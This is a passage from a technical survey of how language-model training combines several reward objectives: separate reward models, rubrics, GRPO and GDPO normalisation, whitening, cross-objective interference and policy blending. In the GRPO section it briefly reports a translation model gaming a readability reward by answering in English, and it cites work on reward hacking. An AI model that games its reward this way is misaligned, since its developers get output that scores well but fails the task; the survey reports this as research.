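Training one model per objective separates the objectives most completely. Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, did this for a dozen qualities, such as factuality, toxicity and conciseness. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of responses on one quality at a time, and Williams trained a separate preference model on the comparisons for each quality. Williams then tried seven functions for combining the models' scores, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and a geometric mean.

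The combined scores predicted human preferences better than a single model trained on general AI feedback. Crowdworkers also preferred a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the combined scores to one trained on the single model's score, by a large margin. The advantage shrank as the trained models got larger, and the largest was very small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems.

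For the separate models, Williams mostly used adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters added to a frozen network. In tests on GPT-2, the adapters did as well as full models and took up almost no extra memory.

Williams fitted the weights in the weighted sum to human preferences. The score for avoiding flattery got a negative weight, which suggests that the human raters favoured flattery. A developer can set that weight to zero or make it positive without collecting new feedback, but the weighted sum will then predict the raters' choices slightly less well.

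Adding or removing an objective can change the fitted weights of the others, even when their rewards stay the same. Suppose helpfulness, detail and politeness each get a weight of 1, and a response that is one unit more helpful is on average half a unit more detailed. Politeness is unrelated to both. If the developer drops detail and refits the weights by linear regression, helpfulness rises to 1.5 and politeness stays at 1. Refitting makes sense for predicting overall preferences, but a developer who wants to stop rewarding detail should leave the other weights alone, because the extra weight on helpfulness indirectly rewards detail.

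Another design uses less compute by attaching several heads to one network, each a small final component that turns the network's internal features into a score for one objective. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask good research questions, freezes the network and trains only the heads. Its loss adds one term per objective, and no two terms share a trainable parameter, so each head ends up the same whether or not the others exist. But a new objective may depend on differences between responses that the frozen features don't capture.

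Training the network along with the heads gives better features but ties the objectives together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train two kinds of head on a shared network. One learns an overall reward from comparisons, while the others learn to predict ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The loss is

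Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons + squared error on the ratings

Both kinds of head improved when Zhang and colleagues trained on comparisons and rated responses together. They tested the models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. With a 2-billion-parameter model, adding 20,000 rated responses to 40,000 comparisons raised the result for the overall reward from 64.2 to 71.0. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the same data, adding the comparisons to the rated responses raised the result for the average attribute score from 66.0 to 79.9.

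The second improvement also measures how strongly the objectives affect each other. The attribute ratings were the same in both runs, yet adding comparisons raised the accuracy of the average attribute score on safety questions from 54 to 84 per cent. With larger datasets, however, adding comparisons lowered accuracy on a set of hard chat questions from 65 to 61 per cent. If the developer later deletes the overall reward, the attribute scores will still reflect the comparisons.

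Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, compared with 88.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings. The smaller model was also trained on the 40,000 comparisons, so the result is better evidence for combining the two kinds of data than for the architecture. For this test they also added a gating network, which sets the attributes' weights automatically when the model scores a response, so the developer has no fixed trade-off rate to preserve.

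### Ratings carry a scale

A reward fitted to comparisons measures value in units of the annotators' noise, but a reward fitted to ratings does not. Suppose a careful annotator always gives x four points and y two, and a hurried one gives the same ratings on average but with random errors. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average rating, so the gap it learns between x and y is two points for either annotator.

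This works less well near the ends of the scale, where errors can only go one way, and it doesn't help if one annotator gives a four where another would give a three. A shared scale also doesn't determine how much each attribute should count. One of Zhang and colleagues' scoring methods takes the unweighted average of the attributes, so a point of verbosity raises the reward as much as a point of helpfulness. Another averages the attribute scores with the overall reward, which mixes rating points with log-odds.

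According to Zhang and colleagues, good human ratings of several attributes are also hard to collect at scale, and ratings by language models tend to be lower in quality. This is why the researchers wanted to use ordinary comparisons to improve the attribute scores.

### Models of individual annotators

The sources can be people instead of qualities. *Jury Learning* (2022) predicts how each annotator would rate a comment and combines the predictions when the system is used. The developer chooses which annotators sit on the jury and can change them without retraining. For detecting toxic posts, *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) gives the example of prioritising the votes of women and Black people, who are often targets of online harassment.

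These models can only be trained on datasets that record which annotator gave each label. *Venire* (2024) explains that they generally learn a representation for each annotator's identifier but don't need several people to label the same item.

In a test on 550 juries, each made up of ten annotators who had labelled the same comment, the predicted average rating was off by 0.27 points on average. Errors about individuals partly cancel out in an average of ten, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the model can represent a single dissenter. The juries also consisted of whoever had happened to label the comment, whereas a developer would choose the jurors deliberately.

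Adding a juror is harder than removing one, because the model may have no labels from the new juror. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tests a newer model on annotators inside and outside the training data. The newer model matched or beat jury learning on every dataset and trained about twice as fast. But predicting a new juror's views from demographics assumes the juror thinks like others in the same group.

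Annotator models also learn from everyone's labels at once. Removing a juror removes that juror's vote completely, but their labels have already affected the predictions for the other jurors.

| Design | To reweight or drop an objective | What remains of a dropped objective | To add an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models or adapters | Change the combining function | Nothing | Train one more model or adapter |
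| Heads on a frozen network | Change the combining function | Nothing | Train one more head, if the features suffice |
| Heads and network trained together | Change the combining function | Its effect on the shared features | Freeze the network and add a head, or retrain and change every score |
| Model of individual annotators | Change the jury | Its effect on the other predictions | Predict from the person's characteristics, or retrain |

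### Why overall comparisons are not enough

All these designs need data labeled with the objective or person each judgment came from. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a developer can learn without such labels. An expert compares two options and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because the objectives conflict. The developer knows only how many objectives there are.

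In the model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum and standard deviation of the reward gaps. A larger standard deviation makes "incomparable" more likely. The answers are enough to recover the sum, but not the separate objectives.

Suppose the gaps on three objectives are 2, −1 and −1. Gaps of 1.73, −1.73 and 0 have the same sum and the same spread, so they predict the same answers. The rotation of the three rewards that turns the first set of gaps into the second also preserves the predictions for every other pair, so more comparisons don't help. If the developer then deletes the third objective, the remaining gaps add up to +1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the data don't determine what effect the deletion should have.

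With two objectives, the developer can't tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. An expert whose true gaps are 3 and −1 gives the same answers as one whose gaps are 1.5 and 0.5 but who is four times as sensitive to conflict. Deleting the first objective leaves a gap of −1 for the first expert and +0.5 for the second, so the two experts favour opposite options.

Drago and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the unweighted sum is still optimal. Developers therefore lose nothing by training on that sum unless they intend to change the objectives, in which case they should ask about each objective separately.

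### Adding rewards so that they act like a logical "and"

Once the rewards are separate, the developer has to choose F. In a weighted sum, the trade-off rates are constant, so a response can make up for any weakness with enough strength elsewhere. Wang and colleagues derive an alternative from the assumption that a response should be good on every objective.

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(R/β). Suppose the developer would like to multiply it by P(good)^(1/β) instead. At β = 1, this gives the same distribution as sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the responses judged good. The two factors are equal if

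R = log P(good)

Now let "good" mean preferred to some reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model that probability is σ(r − r_ref), so R = log σ(r − r_ref). With several objectives, assume that once the prompt and response are fixed, the judgments on different objectives are independent. The probability of being good on all of them is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

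R = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂_ref) + …

Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on each of two objectives with one that does so 45 per cent of the time on the first and 99 per cent on the second. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for both responses, so training on their sum favours neither. The probability of being good on both objectives is 81 per cent for the balanced response and 45 per cent for the other, so training on the transformed rewards with β at 1 multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the other by 1.8.

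A third objective adds its own term and does not change the other two. If both responses beat the reference on the third objective 80 per cent of the time, the factor remains 1.8. If the balanced response beats the reference 50 per cent of the time and the other response does so 90 per cent of the time, the factor falls to 1.01.

The same holds in the drain case, with the short answer y as the reference on every objective, β set to 1 and equal starting probabilities. The trained policy gives x, y and z probabilities of 45, 42 and 13 per cent with the safety source, and 30, 28 and 42 per cent without it. Response x is 1.07 times as likely as y with or without the safety source.

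The trade-off rates do vary, because the slope of log σ is the probability that the response is *not* good. An objective on which a response already does well therefore has little further influence:

| Chance of being good on A | Chance of being good on B | Units of B that offset one unit of A, for small changes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 5 |
| 45% | 99% | 55 |

For a given response, the trade-off rate between objectives A and B doesn't depend on any third objective. But adding a third objective may lead the policy to produce different responses, where that rate is different. A developer who adds an objective could therefore see the balance between helpfulness and brevity shift, even though the formula's terms for those two haven't changed.

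The trade-off also depends on the reference responses. If the developer makes the helpfulness standard stricter by raising its reference reward by 1, x becomes 1.48 times as likely as y instead of 1.07 times. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's own responses. To keep trade-offs stable, a developer should keep these references fixed when the objectives or the model change.

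The independence assumption fails when objectives overlap, and a copied objective counts twice, as it does in a weighted sum.

In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, summing the transformed rewards improved helpfulness and harmlessness together more than summing the raw rewards did, at every strength of the KL penalty tested. The experiments covered only two objectives, and one of the two judges was a reward model trained on the same preference data, so the size of the benefit in other settings is uncertain.

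Other curved functions have a similar effect. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) proposes summing a term for each objective, which is log(1 + r) if its reward r is positive and 1 − e^(−r) if it is negative. A small improvement then counts 80 times as much at a reward of −3 as at +3. On three of four simple grid-world tasks, an agent using this function learned faster than one with a fixed safety threshold. Each objective still has its own term, and the result still depends on which level of each objective the developer scores as zero.

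### Rubrics

Many developers now get separate rewards from rubrics, which are written checklists that a language model applies to each response. They can add an objective by writing another criterion, without training a reward model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard reward as the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total positive weight. The language model scores each criterion separately. If it instead gives the whole checklist a single score, there are no separate rewards to add or remove.

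*RUBAS* (2026), a rubric method for the safety of AI agents, also divides by the total weight, and a developer can switch off a dimension by setting its weight to zero. Switching one off makes differences on the remaining dimensions affect the combined reward more, but preserves the trade-off rates between them.

With a weighted sum, an answer can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric for the drain question gives 5 points for not recommending a toxic mixture and 2 points for each of four style criteria. An answer that recommends the mixture could meet all four style criteria and score 8 out of 13, beating a safe answer that meets only one of them and scores 7.

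*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this with a gate. The reward is zero if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or between 0.5 and 1 on two or more. But the gate also violates independence of unconcerned sources. Suppose response x has a higher total than response y, but x scores between 0.5 and 1 on one essential criterion while y fully meets them all. The developer then adds an essential criterion on which both score 0.8. Response x now has two partial scores and gets zero, so y ranks above it, even though they score the same on the new criterion.

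*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a more limited option, grouping criteria that must all hold and scoring each group as one item. Criteria within a group depend on each other, but each group still adds to the total independently. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of the dependencies between criteria and uses it to adjust their scores. Deleting a criterion from such a graph can change how much the connected ones contribute.

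Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence, even in a plain sum. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the difference between its average score on responses that meet it and on those that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times this gain. When a Mistral-7B judge scored criteria in log-odds, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

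When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, the rankings got worse. The share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. One reason is that dividing a criterion's score by a small gain magnifies the noise in that score. It can therefore be better to give less influence to a criterion that the judge detects poorly, but then replacing the judge changes the trade-off rates, even if the rubric stays the same.

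The proposed method instead limits how far any one criterion can separate two responses, and estimates that limit from the scores of the current group of responses. It ranked responses more accurately than the alternatives tested. However, a criterion's contribution depends on which other responses are in the group.

In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) change the weights during training. They multiply each criterion's weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P measures how fully the best current responses meet that criterion. A criterion at 90 per cent then counts a twenty-fifth as much as one at 50 per cent. To estimate P, they count responses with a high total reward more heavily. Adding a criterion changes which responses have a high total reward, so it can change the balance between the existing criteria.

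Their experiments give average scores over six benchmarks for several ways of combining the same kind of rubric scores. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Combining function | Average score |
|---|---|
| No rubric training | 54.4 |
| Minimum score | 61.3 |
| Veto by hard rules | 61.4 |
| Sum with equal weights | 65.5 |
| Sum with weights predicted by GPT-4o | 66.4 |
| Adaptive weights, from equal weights | 67.9 |
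| Adaptive weights, from GPT-4o's weights | 68.9 |

Weighted sums also beat the minimum and the veto on average for the two smaller models. Williams, however, couldn't distinguish the differences between the seven functions from noise when training GPT-2-medium. The newer study used much stronger models, so the choice of function probably matters in current practice. But the benchmarks measured response quality, and a function that scores well on them may still behave badly when the developer changes the criteria.

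### Adding an objective after deployment

If objectives are separate, a developer might hope to add new ones to a system already in use. *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) claims this is possible for a simulated traffic light. One network learned to minimise the number of stops and another to minimise waiting time. Each network estimates the future reward from switching the light or leaving it alone. The system rescales each network's two estimates to sum to one, weights them by the votes of the approaching drivers, and picks the action with the higher total. It polls the drivers every five seconds and can change the weights without retraining.

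When used alone, the first network never switched the light, so one road waited forever, and the second switched it constantly. Voting produced a compromise between stops and waiting in all six traffic conditions, with results averaged over 100 runs in each. Weights in proportion to the votes generally worked better than majority rule. But in light traffic, a single network trained on a product of the two objectives did better on both.

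This supports reweighting, but Korecki and colleagues trained both objectives in advance and never added a third. They say using more than two objectives needs further study, and there are several reasons to expect difficulties.

Each network's estimates are calculated as if its own objective will control every later decision. The stops network's estimates are based on the light never switching again, which is wrong once other objectives influence the decisions. Adding an objective changes the system's future behaviour and could make all the existing estimates less accurate.

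The rescaling doesn't remove differences in units either. Suppose the votes are equal, and one network scores switching 1 unit above staying while the other scores it 2 units below. The rescaled leads are 0.46 for switching and 0.76 for staying, so the light stays as it is. If the first network's rewards were ten times as large, its lead would be almost 1 and the light would switch.

The voting method can also change the balance between the old objectives. Suppose 100 drivers split evenly between stops and waiting, and the developer then adds emissions as a third option. If 20 of the drivers who voted for stops switch to emissions, the ratio of stops to waiting falls from 1 to 0.6, though nobody has changed their mind about those two. Asking every driver to score each objective separately, with no fixed total to divide among them, would preserve the old ratio but let drivers gain influence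 by exaggerating.

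## How policy training changes the weights of objectives

Adding a new objective can change how much the old ones count, even when a developer fits a separate reward to each objective and adds the rewards with fixed weights. This happens when the training algorithm rescales the combined reward before using it, as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does.

### How GRPO rescales a sum

For each response in a group sampled for the same prompt, GRPO adds up the weighted rewards to get a total R and then computes

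A = (R − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

This number is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose half the responses to a coding prompt pass a test and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The standard deviation is 0.5, so passes have an advantage of +1 and failures −1, a gap of 2. If the developer adds a style reward that is uncorrelated with passing and has a standard deviation of 5, the standard deviation of the total reward becomes √(0.5² + 5²) ≈ 5.02. For two responses with equally good style, the gap in advantage between a pass and a failure is then only 1/5.02, or about 0.2.

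Within the group, passing and style still trade off at the rate the developer chose, because both rewards are divided by the same standard deviation. But on prompts where every response gets the same style score, the standard deviation is still 0.5 and a pass is still worth 2 units. The new reward has therefore cut the test's influence by 90 per cent on some prompts and left it unchanged on others. The same network answers all the prompts, so this affects other objectives too. If brevity matters mainly on prompts where style doesn't vary, its influence grows tenfold relative to that of correctness on prompts where style does vary, although nobody changed either weight.

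Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that the variance of the total reward is the sum of all the individual rewards' variances and covariances. In their example with three rewards, the variance of one reward with a large numerical scale makes up 91 per cent of this sum. Rewards that rise and fall together have positive covariance, which also increases the sum and so shrinks every advantage in the group.

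The division can also reduce the effect of changing a weight. If the developer halves the weight of style, a pass becomes worth 0.39 units, but the effect of one standard deviation of style falls by only 1.5 per cent. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an added reward accounted for most of the spread within each group. The largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9 when that reward's coefficient was varied over a tenfold range, and the agents' performance collapsed at every setting.

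Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's effective weight by its correlation with the advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. They also trained models to translate English into Japanese, with a reward for accuracy and a more variable reward for readability. GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English.

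The translation failure is due more to the lack of a common scale than to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A variant of GRPO without this division had a milder form of the same problem, with readability at 0.77 and accuracy at 0.63.

### Effects on the optimum and on the path

Rescaling can change the policy where training would eventually settle (the optimum) or only the series of policies along the way (the path). Without a KL penalty, and if the network can treat every prompt separately, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the path. The response with the highest total still has the highest advantage, so training reaches the same policy at a different speed.

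*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with a single pass-or-fail reward, GRPO maximises an increasing function of the probability of success, p. In the idealised case of a very large group, the slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small gain at a success rate of 99 per cent counts about five times as much as the same gain at 50 per cent. A real network has to compromise between prompts when it can't succeed on all of them, and this weighting changes the balance it settles on.

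The optimum also moves because GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation but does not divide the KL penalty. This has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation. In the drain case, suppose that β is 1, the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, and the developer computes the standard deviation once, under that policy. The standard deviation is then 0.74 with the safety source and 0.45 without it. The trained policy makes x 2.6 times as likely as y with the source and 4.6 times as likely without it. If the summed reward is not divided, x is twice as likely as y in both cases.

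GRPO recalculates the standard deviation as the policy changes, so these figures are only an illustration. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) analyses the policies GRPO converges to and finds that they don't follow the exponential formula for ordinary penalised training.

Experiments also provide evidence that dividing by the standard deviation can move the optimum. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. The division moved the predicted settling point by up to 0.19 on a probability scale, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the predictions. Ordinary rewards don't depend on the group, so the shift may be a different size for them.

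### Normalising each reward separately

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes the order of operations:

1. For each reward, subtract its group mean and divide by its group standard deviation.
2. Multiply the results by the developer's weights and add them up.
3. Rescale these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

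In the coding example, passes and failures are 2 units apart after the second step whether or not style varies. The last step divides the advantages on every prompt by the same number, so adding style no longer shifts the balance between prompts. Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed normalising each reward before adding them together, without the batch step. They prove that if K rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale.

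Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent and formatted 80.7 per cent of its responses correctly, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3 per cent accuracy but never learned the format.

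Another of their experiments comes closer to testing what happens when an objective is added. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code with rewards for passing tests and for short, correct answers, then trained it again with a further reward for code that runs without errors. These are the changes, in percentage points, in the pass rate and in the share of responses over the length limit:

| Benchmark | GRPO, pass rate | GRPO, too long | GDPO, pass rate | GDPO, too long |
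|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | +0.9 | +6.0 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| CodeContests | +2.4 | +5.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Codeforces | +1.4 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −4.8 |
| Taco | −0.7 | +2.9 | −3.3 | −0.2 |

GDPO kept to the length limit better when the objective was added, but its pass rate fell on all four benchmarks and lost most of its lead over GRPO's. A new objective should change behaviour somewhat even if the other weights stay the same, so these figures don't show how much of the shift came from a change in effective weights.

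Other researchers' comparisons are mixed. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) report in *BalCapRLa* that normalising each reward separately improved image captioning. On four coding benchmarks, however, Hu and colleagues found that GDPO and GRPO averaged within 0.2 points of each other for three model sizes, but GDPO was 1.6 points ahead for the largest. Their own method keeps GRPO's sum but divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations. In the coding example, a pass would be worth 1 unit where style is constant and 0.71 where it varies, a much smaller difference than GRPO's. Their method beat GRPO's average by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

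#### When a weight has little effect

Changing an objective's weight under GDPO doesn't always change behaviour. On mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a competition benchmark, by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

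They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn. That affects the course of training, since the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. But the result may also reflect the optimal policy, because a model that can almost always meet a length limit with little loss on other objectives should do so under a wide range of weights.

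Their remedy is to give the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent and the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Lowering the weight of the length reward then steadily relaxed the length limit. But the length reward now depends on correctness, so a developer can't remove the correctness objective without redefining the length objective.

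#### Rewards that barely vary

Separate normalisation also gives each reward a different weight on every prompt, equal to the written weight divided by the reward's standard deviation on that prompt. The trade-off rate between two objectives therefore depends on which responses the policy currently produces. A third objective can change this rate only indirectly, by changing the policy.

The division can also magnify noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model has nearly mastered one objective, so its scores on that objective vary by only ±0.05. GDPO scales this noise up to ±1.41, comparable to the 1.73 it gives a real difference on the other objective, and puts two responses in the wrong order that GRPO ranks correctly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a related effect with GRPO, where dropping the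 division helped when rewards were continuous and noisy but made little difference when they were pass-or-fail.

He and colleagues instead divide each objective's standard deviation by its mean and weight the objective by its share of the total. Adding this to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8 to 34.0 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6 to 36.6 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model. Because the shares sum to one, an objective gains weight whenever the model masters another. The methods in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) and *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also shift weight away from mastered objectives. Such methods may train better models, but they change the trade-off rates between objectives throughout training.

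### Correlated rewards and whitening

Normalising rewards separately doesn't remove the correlations between them. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that the covariance of a normalised reward k with the weighted sum is

wₖ + Σ wⱼ ρⱼₖ, summed over the other rewards j

where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between rewards j and k. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, length has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.5. The covariance for length is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so most of its apparent influence comes from accuracy. A copied objective is the extreme case.

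WAS-PO estimates the matrix Σ of correlations between the rewards and multiplies the normalised rewards by Σ^(−1/2). This step, called whitening, replaces the rewards with uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards. WAS-PO then applies the developer's weights to these components and adds them.

In the example, the weights on the normalised rewards change from 1 to 1.03 for accuracy and from 0.3 to 0.04 for length. Length loses most of its weight because accuracy already accounts for much of length's variation. By design, an objective's influence depends on the other objectives, so length's weight returns to 0.3 if the developer removes accuracy.

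A stronger correlation can make a weight negative. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, b becomes negative when the correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²), which is 0.55 here. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights become 2.94 and −2.01, so training penalizes the model for earning the length reward if accuracy stays the same.

This occurred in an experiment on school mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for correct answers in the right format. The two rewards were nearly identical at first, with a correlation of about 0.98. Responses that were correct but badly formatted then had the highest advantages. The average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training, while accuracy kept rising.

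On tool calling, WAS-PO compared better with GDPO in training than in testing. With three rewards, its average training reward was 3.8 per cent higher than GDPO's, and it was higher in all seven runs. With four rewards it was 3.9 per cent higher over three runs, but with two it was 1.5 per cent lower. On new prompts with three rewards, WAS-PO's accuracy was 43.8 per cent and GDPO's was 44.6, a difference within the noise. With four rewards, WAS-PO's accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower. WAS-PO also normalises over the whole batch instead of each group, and Olaleye and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the two changes with three or four rewards. They don't recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new prompts.

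They also acknowledge that the case for whitening depends on what the weights mean. If the weights apply to the rewards themselves, correlation needs no correction, and whitening moves the optimum away from the one the developer specified. If correlated rewards are repeated evidence, some discount makes sense, but whitening doesn't give quite the right one. For example, two near-copies weighted 1 each end up with effective weights of about 0.71, so together they count as 1.41 instead of 1.

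### When some objectives improve and others get worse

An objective can decline during training even if its weight never changes. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference and derive a law for when it happens. A small training step of size η multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × combined reward), up to a common factor. To a first approximation, the average of objective m then changes by

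η × covariance of objective m with the combined reward

The covariance is over responses from the current policy. If responses with a high combined reward tend to score low on an objective, that objective gets worse. In the drain case, with the three responses equally likely and every source given a weight of one, the covariances are:

| Objective | With safety | Without safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.03 | 0.23 |
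| Brevity | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| Safety | 0.71 | – |

Brevity declines because the long answer, x, has the highest total. Removing safety makes this decline much slower, since training then also favours the short answer z.

When the reward is a weighted sum, each covariance in the table is a sum with one term per source. Removing safety deletes its term and leaves the others unchanged. Interference can therefore occur even when the rewards combine as the developer intended, because the other objectives have a stronger effect on the responses the model currently produces. This means that interference alone doesn't prove the weights have changed.

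Lu and Jiang compared seven existing ways of combining objectives on three small Qwen models, with pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With every method, the objectives interfered with each other on some models, although they didn't conflict by the usual test of comparing their gradients (the directions in which each would change the model's parameters). In some runs, accuracy quickly fell as answers became short and clear, while other runs maintained accuracy but neglected conciseness and clarity. One of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, could improve on all three objectives under the same procedures.

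The law describes a single small training step, so it is evidence about the course of training. Its sign can also flip as the policy changes, so an objective can improve early in training and decline later. Lu and Jiang also give conditions under which training reaches the highest combined reward, but note that individual objectives can still decline when those conditions are met.

Their remedy, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation, sets a target for each objective's covariance with the training signal and raises the objective's weight whenever a running average of that covariance falls below the target. The targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each other objective. On Qwen3-1.7B, this method had the highest accuracy, with competitive conciseness and clarity. On the other two models, another method had slightly higher accuracy but did worse on the other objectives.

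The three weights started out equal, but the weight on accuracy grew exponentially faster than the others. A developer who uses this method chooses targets instead of trade-off rates. Adding an objective that conflicts with accuracy would lower accuracy's covariance and could raise its weight further.

### Handling conflicts without a reward model

Developers can also train a policy directly on comparisons with the loss from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The loss treats β × log(π / π_ref) as the response's reward, so there is no separate reward model. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes one such loss for each objective, and its method, RACO, adjusts the training step when the losses conflict.

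RACO starts from the weighted average of the objectives' gradients, then searches nearby for a step that does more for whichever objective would benefit least. In a large network this correction can overshoot and favour an objective that the developer weighted lightly, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer set.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. Across five settings of the weights, RACO achieved better combinations of the two objectives than the two comparison methods, on both a Qwen and a Llama model. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved quality on the Llama model, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

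Results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less uniform. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, giving priority to harmlessness. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, it chose RACO's answers more often in all eight comparisons (53 to 77 per cent of the time). With equal weights, it chose them more often in only five of the eight.

These gains come from the parameters following a better path during training. Chen and colleagues prove that any policy the training converges to is a critical point of the original weighted loss, where a small change to the parameters would not reduce that loss to first order. A large network can have many critical points, so the correction may still affect which one training reaches.

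Adding weighted DPO losses amounts to mixing the objectives' comparisons in proportion to their weights, so the weighted loss has the same drawback as a pooled reward. If one objective's annotators are indifferent but have to pick a winner, that objective dilutes the others. RACO can't prevent this because it leaves the weighted loss unchanged.

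## Combining trained policies instead of rewards

A developer can avoid retraining every time the objectives change by blending policies that were each trained on one objective. The two main ways to blend them are to multiply their probabilities and to average their parameters.

### Multiplying policies

Under a KL penalty, the best policy πᵢ for a source's reward rᵢ is proportional to the reference policy times exp(rᵢ / β). Raise each source's policy to the power of its weight wᵢ and multiply the results:

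π₁(x)^w₁ × π₂(x)^w₂ × … ∝ π_ref(x)^(w₁ + w₂ + …) × exp((w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + …) / β)

If the weights sum to one, the right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) state in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that this requires each policy to be exactly optimal for its own reward and all policies to share the same reference policy and β. If one policy was trained with half the β of the others, its objective gets twice its intended weight.

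Real policies are never exactly optimal. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the MOD method, bounds the resulting shortfall. If every policy's log-probability for every whole answer is within L of the ideal, and no policy is further than C from the reference in KL divergence, the product falls short of the best policy by at most 2e^C × L. But L can be large for long answers, because errors on individual tokens add up.

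### When a policy joins or leaves

If the weights don't sum to one, as can happen when a developer drops an objective, the product contains the wrong power of the reference policy.

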